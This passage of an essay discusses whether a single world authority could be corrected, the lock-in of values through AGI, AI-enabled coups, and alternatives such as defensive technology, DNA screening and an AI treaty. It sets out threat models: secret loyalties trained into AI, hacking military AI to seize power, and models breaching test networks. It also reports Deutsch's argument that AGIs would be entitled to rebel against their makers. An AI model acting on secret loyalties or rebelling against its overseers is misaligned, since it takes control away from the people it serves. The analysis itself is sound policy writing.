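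The universal surveillance in Bostrom's remedy is also likely to arrive before the world authority. He observes that governments' ability to watch their own citizens is growing much faster than global governance. For some time, then, rival states might each have something like a Panopticon, with no authority above them. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Governments that could also see everything their citizens did would find it easier to fight a long war and to silence anyone who opposed it.

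States could lower the risk by building the authority gradually and by consent, as European countries have pooled some of their powers since the 1950s. But governments have little reason to give up their weapons until a disaster happens, and then they might have only days to agree.

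## Could a mistaken world authority be corrected?

Governments that had only days to agree on a world authority would almost certainly make mistakes in designing it, and even a carefully planned authority would make mistakes later. People have removed or reformed many bad governments, but usually with some help from outside the country.

### How people have got rid of bad regimes

Foreign armies ended two of the worst regimes after opponents inside Germany and Cambodia had failed to overthrow them. The Allies destroyed Nazi rule in 1945, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979.

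Other countries mattered at nearly every step in the fall of East Germany's government, though none invaded. Roughly three million people had left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Most of those who stayed could watch West German television and see how much better their neighbours lived. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands more East Germans escaped. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces did not shoot, and the large Soviet army in East Germany stayed in its barracks. The Wall opened a month later.

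People can move their money out of a country as well as leave it themselves. After winning the French election of 1981, François Mitterrand nationalised banks and raised public spending. Investors moved money abroad, the franc fell, and in 1983 he changed his economic policy.

Seeing other countries can also change the minds of future rulers. In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a rising Soviet politician, stopped at a supermarket in Houston. He later wrote that the full shelves made him feel sick with despair for the Soviet people.

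Rulers also fall when their subordinates stop obeying orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, describe a similar loss of support in Tunisia. When protests drove out the dictator Zine Ben Ali in 2011, soldiers and civilians who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

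A ruler's death sometimes brings change. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government began releasing more than a million prisoners. But when assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over and the regime carried on.

Finally, people in power may change the system themselves. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds and found that the two most common ways they ended were coups and changes guided by the incumbents. Changes by incumbents include autocrats allowing free elections and elected presidents making themselves autocrats.

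The table shows which of these routes would remain under a single world authority.

| Route | One authority with human staff | One authority with AI soldiers, police and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by rivals | Closed | Closed |
| Comparison with freer neighbours | Only between regions, or with the past | Weaker still if AI filters what people can read |
| Exit of people and capital | Only between regions | The same, but rulers would miss the workers less |
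| Revolt | Open, without foreign help | Much harder |
| Defection of soldiers and officials | Open, but defectors have nowhere to flee | Closed, unless the AI refuses unlawful orders |
| The ruler's death | Open | Uncertain, since AI could keep following a dead ruler's instructions |
| Reform by the rulers | Open | Open, unless they have bound the AI to fixed goals |

The first three routes require somewhere that is governed differently. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. A federation whose regions had different policies would still let people move between them and compare results to some extent.

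AI weakens the ways of correcting a regime that depend on its own people. Strikes have worked because governments need workers. In 1980, strikes in Poland's shipyards forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI could displace human workers and leave most people with far less economic and political power. A government that needed neither its people's work nor their help in keeping order could ignore a general strike.

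### How long do autocracies last?

Geddes and her co-authors counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries that had over a million people in 2009. Those regimes ruled for a combined 4,587 years. If all of them had ended by 2010, one would have ended for every 16 years of rule, or about 6% a year. At that rate, only about one regime in 500 would last a century. Some were still in power in 2010, so the true rate was lower.

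Regimes vary widely around that average. The same family has ruled Oman since the 1740s, while some military governments have lasted only months. The count also depends on how researchers define a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime under two shahs, while Djuve and colleagues split that period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the years both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, and Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy.

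Ending a bad regime does not always correct its mistakes. More than half of the autocracies that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as the Shah's did in 1979. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die". That is a reasonable summary of the past two centuries, but every regime they studied had neighbours and relied on human soldiers. Coups alone account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular removals of leaders between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Nobody can calculate from these records how long a regime would last if it had no neighbours and its army could not mutiny.

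### What happens when nobody dares to criticise

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 shows how much harm a government can do before it changes course. It grew out of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million.

In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the campaign's failures. Mao circulated the letter among the party's leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then punished several million people as "right opportunists", and officials continued the policies Peng had criticised. China exported about four million tonnes of grain that year, and the death rate peaked in 1960. In Xinyang, a prefecture of some eight million people, at least a million died. The journalist Yang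 Jisheng reports in his history *Tombstone* that officials there guarded the roads and held back 12,000 letters to stop news of the famine from getting out.

The party began to retreat in late 1960. It let farmers have small private plots again, and in 1961 it imported nearly six million tonnes of grain, mostly from Canada and Australia. If a world authority had imposed the same farming policy everywhere, there might have been no surplus to import.

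The economist Amartya Sen generalized from such cases in *Development as Freedom* (1999), writing that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that newspapers and opposition politicians tell the government that people are starving, and that ministers who face an election have a strong motive to act. He also argued that famine is usually easy to prevent once a government tries, because it rarely affects more than a small share of the population, and the state can give those people paid work or food. India had a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule and wartime censorship, but has had nothing comparable since independence. Sen also quoted Mao, who told party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leaders would not know what was happening below them.

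The political scientist Olivier Rubin disputed the claim in 2009, citing three cases from countries with elected governments: the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. People died of hunger in these crises, but whether they count as famines depends on the definition, and all were far smaller than China's famine. Wealth also complicates the comparison between democracies and other countries, since rich countries are more often democratic and would rarely have famines anyway.

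Ireland is a more troubling case for anyone designing a world government. About a million people died there in the famine of 1845–52, although the United Kingdom had a parliament and a free press that reported the deaths. Few Irish people could vote, and Irish members were a minority in Parliament. Sen reasonably regards Ireland as having been under alien rule, but a poor region could be in much the same position under an elected world authority if most voters lived far away and did not care.

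Sen and his colleague Jean Drèze themselves pointed out another limit. Because of ordinary poverty and poor health care, nearly four million more people died in India each year than would have died at China's death rate. These extra deaths matched the toll of the Chinese famine about every eight years. Indian newspapers and opposition parties had prevented sudden, visible disasters but had done much less about everyday hunger.

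The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Sen's, that free criticism makes a government much less likely to let millions of its own voters starve without noticing or caring. If a world authority silenced its critics, people everywhere would lose this protection at the same time.

### Why rivals make total rule hard to keep

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last. The worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long in their most extreme form. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, as Caplan notes in an extract in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. He wanted to know whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived in that form or whether the world was just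 lucky.

Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. If the state cuts its future leaders off from freer countries, it falls behind those countries in technology and wealth, but if it lets them look, some will lose their faith, as Yeltsin did in Houston. A world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no freer country to see or to fall behind. New technology could also help a totalitarian government last. Caplan mentions drugs that lengthen a dictator's life and genetic screening that would let a government choose loyal people.

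Caplan's argument requires only that a dictator's successor may govern differently, as Stalin's and Mao's successors did. It is therefore compatible with evidence that regimes usually survive a dictator's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that a death is especially likely to cause a crisis when the dictator had concentrated great power in his own hands.

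In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In the chapter he adds that the chance would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25% if only one country remained. He admits that these numbers are guesses, but his argument clearly depends heavily on the existence of rival countries. He fears that exaggerated talk of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, and that unification might then be the greater threat.

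The law professor Ilya Somin similarly argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that a global totalitarian regime could outlast all earlier ones because no rival could overthrow it or set a better example. But he thinks that even if a world government were established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

### How AI could keep a regime from changing

Dictators may lose their rivals and still grow old, and their officials may still change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly everything that people can do with their minds, could remove these sources of change as well. Their argument has four steps:

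1. **Recording the goals.** A written constitution leaves gaps, and later generations read its words differently. An AGI that understood what the founders wanted could apply their values to cases they had never thought of. A detailed simulation of a founder's brain might do the same.
2. **Preserving the record.** Computers can store many copies of such a mind, compare them regularly and repair any copy that differs from the majority.
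3. **Carrying out the goals.** AGI systems could do the work of officials, soldiers and police. They would not age, and if one began to drift from its original values, the others could replace it with a fresh copy. In a difficult case, they could start up a stored copy of the original mind and ask it.
4. **Defending the institution.** If the institution began with far more economic and military power than anyone else, it could watch for rebellions and suppress them early. It could also spread its computers widely enough to survive natural disasters.

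The second step is the easiest to accept. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong by the end of a year, and the institution keeps three copies and compares them annually. The chance that at least two copies are wrong about a given bit, which would make the majority wrong, is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion. The same procedure would also preserve any mistake the founders had made.

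Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that it would be technically possible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They leave open how likely anyone is to do this. The institution would have to become dominant, and it would need AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's own case that this century may be the most important in history. It calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, later supplied much of the missing detail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power is not enough to show that people will lose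 control permanently, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why the available means of correction would fail. *AGI and Lock-in* does explain this, provided that its assumptions about AGI hold.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a regime might not need to suppress its opponents everywhere. It argues that if people settle other star systems and each proves very hard to attack, whoever owns them at the start could keep them indefinitely. But defence that strong would protect every owner, so if a thousand independent societies got there first, all of them would stay independent and could keep observing one another's mistakes.

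### Who might seize power with AI?

A small group might seize control of a world authority even if it began with good intentions and elected leaders. Seizing a country has always required many people to help, or at least to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove this obstacle, because plotters need hardly anyone else if AI can fight, plan and administer for them.

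The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to them, such as military robots that obey a president's every command. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which might go undetected while governments and armies adopted the systems. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

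*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies this analysis to Claude Mythos, the first model to beat the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network. It distinguishes the danger of such a model's capabilities from the question of who decides which institutions may use it. It discusses hacking into autonomous military AI systems as one route to a coup. The institute's later tests make such hacking easier to imagine, though they did not involve weapons.

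A small elite could also gain power without a coup. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that AI could gradually give such a group control of the world's main political and economic decisions. Governments could also use AI for oppression before it becomes very capable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in countries with different kinds of government and finds that the same choices help repression in all of them: merging large stores of personal data, trusting automated decisions too readily, and leaving gaps in oversight. The systems involved were often neither advanced nor especially accurate.

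Someone who seized power in one country today would still face rival countries. 80,000 Hours notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. *Stable totalitarianism* considers permanent totalitarian rule less pressing than several other dangers, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and each step is unlikely. But creating a world authority would complete the first step in advance, so whoever took it over would only have to entrench their rule.

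### Would a static regime defeat itself?

Deutsch expects obedient societies to cope badly with unforeseen problems. A world authority that had locked in its founders' values might do well for centuries and then fail to handle a new disease or a change in the climate.

He also gives a reason to doubt that AGI could rescue it. He thinks a general intelligence must be able to question its own goals, because solving a new problem may require a better goal than the one it started with. Nobody can prove in advance which thoughts such a mind will never have. If its makers forced it to serve a fixed purpose, he argues, it would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some AGIs would, as human slaves do. A regime would have to choose between obedient machines that could not cope with surprises and creative ones that might turn against it.

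This would be a serious problem for the third step of the lock-in argument if obedience and creativity were as incompatible as Deutsch believes. Recent AI gives some reason to doubt that they are so incompatible. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network were inventive in pursuing a goal the testers had set. A regime might also get by with machines that are inventive about methods and never question the goal, though it is unknown whether such machines would be enough for every future problem.

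Even if Deutsch is right, a static regime's collapse would not necessarily correct anything. When a local civilization failed, people elsewhere carried on, but if the only government on Earth failed to stop a plague, everyone might die. Correction could also take a very long time, as it did in Deutsch's own account of prehistory.

### Constitutions, regions and expiry dates

A better-designed authority could tolerate critics. India is an encouraging example, because one state governs about a sixth of humanity and voters regularly replace its government. In 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. In 1977 she called an election, which by most accounts she expected to win. She lost and left office without a foreign army forcing her out.

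Her censorship may have misled her about what voters thought. A ruler with AI that analysed everyone's conversations would be much less likely to make that mistake, and so might never call an election.

Regions can correct a central government's errors too, if it lets them. Anhui, one of the Chinese provinces worst hit by the famine, allowed households to farm their own plots in 1961. Mao stopped the experiment the next year. In 1978, two years after his death, eighteen families in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide the collective's land. The province's new leader tolerated such arrangements and harvests rose. The central government let the practice spread, and by the mid-1980s almost all of rural China farmed this way.

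Regions would be safer if they could act without the central government's permission. They could keep their own police, courts and weapons, and jointly resist the central government if it broke the constitution. But if they were strong enough to succeed, the central government could not prevent every threat to its supremacy, so it would not be a singleton. It might also be unable to force a reluctant region to police a dangerous technology. A singleton can divide power only within itself, for example among a parliament, courts and an executive. These checks stop working if one branch captures the others or if all the branches agree to ignore the rules.

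AI could strengthen such checks. Davidson proposed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast building AI systems that obey the law rather than a president or chief executive, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a parliament or court could examine what the executive was doing. An AI soldier that always refused unlawful orders would be more dependable than human soldiers, who often obey them.

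But somebody has to write those rules, train the systems and update them when the law changes. Whoever controls the updates could remove the refusals, and citizens might not find out until the systems acted. Independent inspectors could test for such changes, though a secret loyalty trained into the AI might be hard to detect. A very rigid design could also fail, because AI that perfectly enforced the founders' laws could stop later generations from repealing bad ones. The AI would need to protect people's ability to amend the law as firmly as it protected the law itself.

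Another safeguard is to make the authority's powers expire unless people renew them. The legal power behind the NSA's telephone programme had an expiry date. Congress renewed it several times, but it lapsed in March 2020 because renewal depended on rival parts of the government, and the House, the Senate and the president could not agree.

The German Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was also due to expire, after four years. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and their parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943, and the power ended only when the Allies defeated him.

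Presidential term limits work in a similar way, and their record is mixed. The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of the presidents who had reached their term limit since 2000 tried to stay longer. They amended the constitution, persuaded judges to reinterpret it or found some other way around it, but none simply ignored it. A world authority's leaders could try all of these methods, and no foreign government could threaten sanctions or shelter their opponents.

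Engineers might make an expiry clause harder to evade by building the authority's AI systems to stop working unless, say, two-thirds of regional parliaments voted every ten years to renew them. A leader who lost the vote would need to rebuild the systems in secret or find people willing to do the systems' work. But if governments had created the authority to stop a germ that anyone could make, switching off the systems could kill everybody, and the authority's leaders could truthfully say so before every vote. The parliaments could safely refuse renewal only if they had another defence against the germ.

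## Can fatal acts be blocked while rivals remain?

Several writers think people could defend themselves against such a germ, and against other black balls, without a world authority. Their proposals range from choosing which inventions to work on first to a treaty that limits AI.

### Choosing what to invent first

A single researcher, donor or government can practise differential technological development without anyone's permission. Bostrom advises scientists not to develop ways for one person to alter the climate, and to think carefully before improving machines that make DNA. He would rather they sped up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

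This could help a little with every type of vulnerability. Spotting an outbreak early limits the harm a lone attacker can do (Type-1). Governments that can detect each other's secret weapons have less reason to strike first out of fear (Type-2a). Cheap solar panels make burning coal less profitable (Type-2b). Physicists can finish checking a theory before they run a risky experiment (Type-0).

But other people may not hold back. Bostrom pictures inventors as a crowd, all reaching into the urn at once. If a hundred laboratories each have a 1% chance of making a dangerous discovery in any year, one of them will make it after about a year on average. If ninety refuse to work on it, the average wait grows to about ten years. Somebody still makes the discovery, but the nine extra years might be enough to prepare a defence.

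People can choose the order of inventions only if they have some idea of what is coming. Ćirković therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies as a "tech tree", like those in strategy games, which show what each invention requires and what it leads to. He compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can't describe every part but knows which groups of parts tend to fail. Researchers could build the tree from expert surveys, patent records and computer simulations, then look for dangerous branches.

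Ćirković expects critics to say that the task is too complex, and replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and in 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann thought computers were near their limits. But these examples also count against the map, because if von Neumann had drawn one in 1949, he would have made the computing branch far too short. Mapping seems most useful for the next steps of a technology that scientists already understand, such as mirror bacteria, and least useful for surprises.

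A map could also help people who want a black ball. Ćirković mentions in a note that Szilard's idea of a chain reaction owed something to H. G. Wells, who had described atomic war in a 1914 novel. Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to found what became the leading AI companies. Mapmakers could keep the dangerous branches secret, but then few outsiders could check those branches for errors.

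### Defence without a guardian

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favour inventions that protect more than they harm and that do not concentrate power. He calls this approach "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

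His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), describes an imagined outbreak of a new virus in 2042. A day after scientists sequence it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern hospital are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because filters already clean the air in their buildings. About 60% wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out within two months.

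Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number, and masks and testing cut the remainder by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person would normally infect fifteen others, which is typical of measles, the same measures only reduce that to 4.5, and the disease keeps spreading.

Filtering the air has a great advantage over policing, because it works even if nobody finds the attackers. If 8,000 people released a germ that the filters could handle, there would be 8,000 small outbreaks. But a clever attacker would look for a germ that spreads some other way, and the filters would do nothing to stop it.

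Buterin objects to Bostrom's freedom tags because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He notes that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, though this remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also rejects a general slowdown, because whoever cheats most successfully would get ahead.

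Defensive acceleration deals mainly with Type-1 vulnerabilities, and could make a Type-2a vulnerability worse. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike, which would make striking first more tempting. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

Buterin was most troubled by the objection from people who expect superintelligent AI within a few years, before anyone could build all these defences. In reply, he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Owners of equipment would also be liable if an AI hacked it and used it to do harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Liability might prevent many survivable disasters, but it would do little to deter acts that would kill everyone, since no lawsuit could follow.

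If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army.

Any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If each had a 1% chance per week of refusing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year would be 79%, but the bodies could restart the chips by signing the following week. The chips would keep running during a real emergency only if all three bodies misjudged it. If each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all three did would be 0.8%. A fallibilist should like this arrangement because it makes a potentially fatal mistake rare by accepting more frequent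 mistakes that can be reversed. Buterin admits that it would work only temporarily, since he expects a laptop to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

Clean air and secure computers also need funding. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective technology profitable enough for companies to favour it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do, somewhat as a carbon tax charges polluters. Governments could estimate the cost of past harm, but would struggle to set a tax on a catastrophe that has never occurred.

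### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

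They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training gets cheaper every year. They also think it would be brittle. If a few companies supplied everyone's AI, one flaw could expose everyone at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a government relied on keeping a model secret, it would have little protection after a thief published it.

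Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that others involve a conflict. Publishing models openly and having several competing regulators would prevent a few companies or officials from controlling AI, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

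Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became important tools of defence. The essay concedes that such changes have done harm, as when fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites while worms were new. They also worry about schools, hospitals and power grids, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. The best models of late 2026 can quickly take over such a system, as tests showed on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which had automated protection but no security team.

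Resilience can reduce the harm from any of Bostrom's types of vulnerability as long as some people survive. Stores of food, for instance, could save many who would otherwise starve after a nuclear war. But resilience can't help after an error that kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such an error from AI, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This is a fair objection to invented percentages, but it is much less persuasive when biologists can explain, step by step, how a particular germ might get past every immune system.

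Governments have also been slow to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together for years, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. They say governments that keep neglecting resilience may have to fall back on harsher and less effective measures.

### Checking orders for DNA

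Kapoor and Narayanan also support better screening of DNA orders, which restricts attackers without restricting AI. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous germs and checks who the customer is, which doesn't require monitoring people who never order DNA.

Screening has serious gaps. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

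Catching 97% of dangerous orders is not much use if attackers can keep trying. If each of 38 companies independently caught 97% of them, an attacker who tried every company would have a 69% chance of getting at least one order through. If the companies shared every alarm and the police acted on the first, one failed order would end the attempt, and the attacker's chance of success would be about 3%. The companies could remain competitors, but all of them would have to join the system. If even one country let its companies stay out, attackers could order from those companies instead.

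Screening works best together with other obstacles. The table shows the yearly risk if screening stops 97% of attempts, laboratory difficulties defeat 99% of the attackers who get past it, clean air and vaccines contain 90% of the germs that are released, and a single uncontained germ would be fatal. It uses Bostrom's figure for the number of would-be attackers, then Deutsch's.

| Obstacles in place | 8,000 attempts a year | 80 attempts a year |
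|---|---|---|
| Screening | practically 100% | 91% |
| Screening and laboratory difficulty | 91% | 2.4% |
| Screening, laboratory difficulty and outbreak defences | 21% | 0.2% |

These percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the obstacles fail independently. AI could weaken two obstacles at once by helping an attacker disguise an order and guiding them through the laboratory work. Still, if few people wanted to attack, three imperfect obstacles could make a large difference without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

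Screening covers only Type-1 vulnerabilities in which the attacker has to buy DNA. It would not stop someone who collected a germ from nature, a government with its own laboratories, or the owner of a DNA-making machine that did no screening of its own.

Nielsen asks whether wider surveillance could be similarly restrained. He imagines "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic acts while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. Outsiders would oversee it, and competing organisations with different motives would do parts of the work. SecureDNA, a free service that screens DNA orders, does something like this on a small scale. It checks the orders in encrypted form, so it can't see what customers are buying. Nielsen has not worked out how to build such a system for a whole society, where it would have to recognise far more than a list of dangerous sequences.

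### An AI treaty between rivals

Some people think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would be a black ball. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that if anyone, anywhere, builds it using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On this view, companies and governments racing to build superintelligence have a Type-2a problem, because each may fear that a rival will build it first. The problem would become Type-1 if a small group could ever afford the training.

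*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

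The treaty would limit training by the number of calculations a computer performs. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be free. Governments would check compliance in four main ways:

1. **Finding the chips.** Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from insiders. Officials would track new chips from the factory.
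2. **Gathering them together.** Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. **Checking their use.** Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips, to see whether their operators were running an existing model or training a new one.
4. **Watching the research.** The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to enforce. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on what the field was doing.

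The fourth measure is the most troubling for a fallibilist, but the treaty would soon fail without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

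The proposal would require much less surveillance than the Panopticon. It would cover perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, and most people would notice little. The United States and China would remain independent rivals. Each could check the other with its own intelligence services, and either could leave, so the coalition would not be a singleton. Unlike the Baruch Plan's authority, the coalition would not own the industry it controlled.

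For other countries, however, it would look much more like a world authority. The governing council would begin with two members so that it could change the rules quickly. A country that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If it kept working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. No country would be free to continue this work and show the others that the danger was exaggerated. Researchers inside the coalition could criticise the ban but could not do the experiments most likely to prove it mistaken.

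Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because the people who controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, might gain permanent power over everyone else. They suggest narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, the world would have accepted the monitoring and the research ban for little benefit.

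The draft may also have come too late for some dangers. It was meant to halt development before anyone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. After that, it warned, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive than controlling training alone. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-protected network. A treaty signed in December 2026 would probably need some of those stricter controls from the start.

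### Where governments and laboratories stand

No government has proposed anything close to this treaty. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks would help people find mistakes, but they would not stop a government or company from going ahead after a warning.

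Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither side put this in a written statement. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the emergency line set up after the Cuban missile crisis was meant to. Without inspections, though, neither country could be sure that the other was keeping to any limit.

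Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is roughly as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

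Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expected such a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could then make a model much better at hacking while its text prediction stayed below the limit. He still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate. A rival's criticism had exposed a weakness in the proposal within days, before anyone had adopted it. But a voluntary agreement would bind only the companies that joined, and the most reckless company would have the least reason to join.

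### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies have not published the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Cryptography keeps bank payments and private messages secret, and lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. The Record reported in December that unpublished discoveries about systems now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer ones, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

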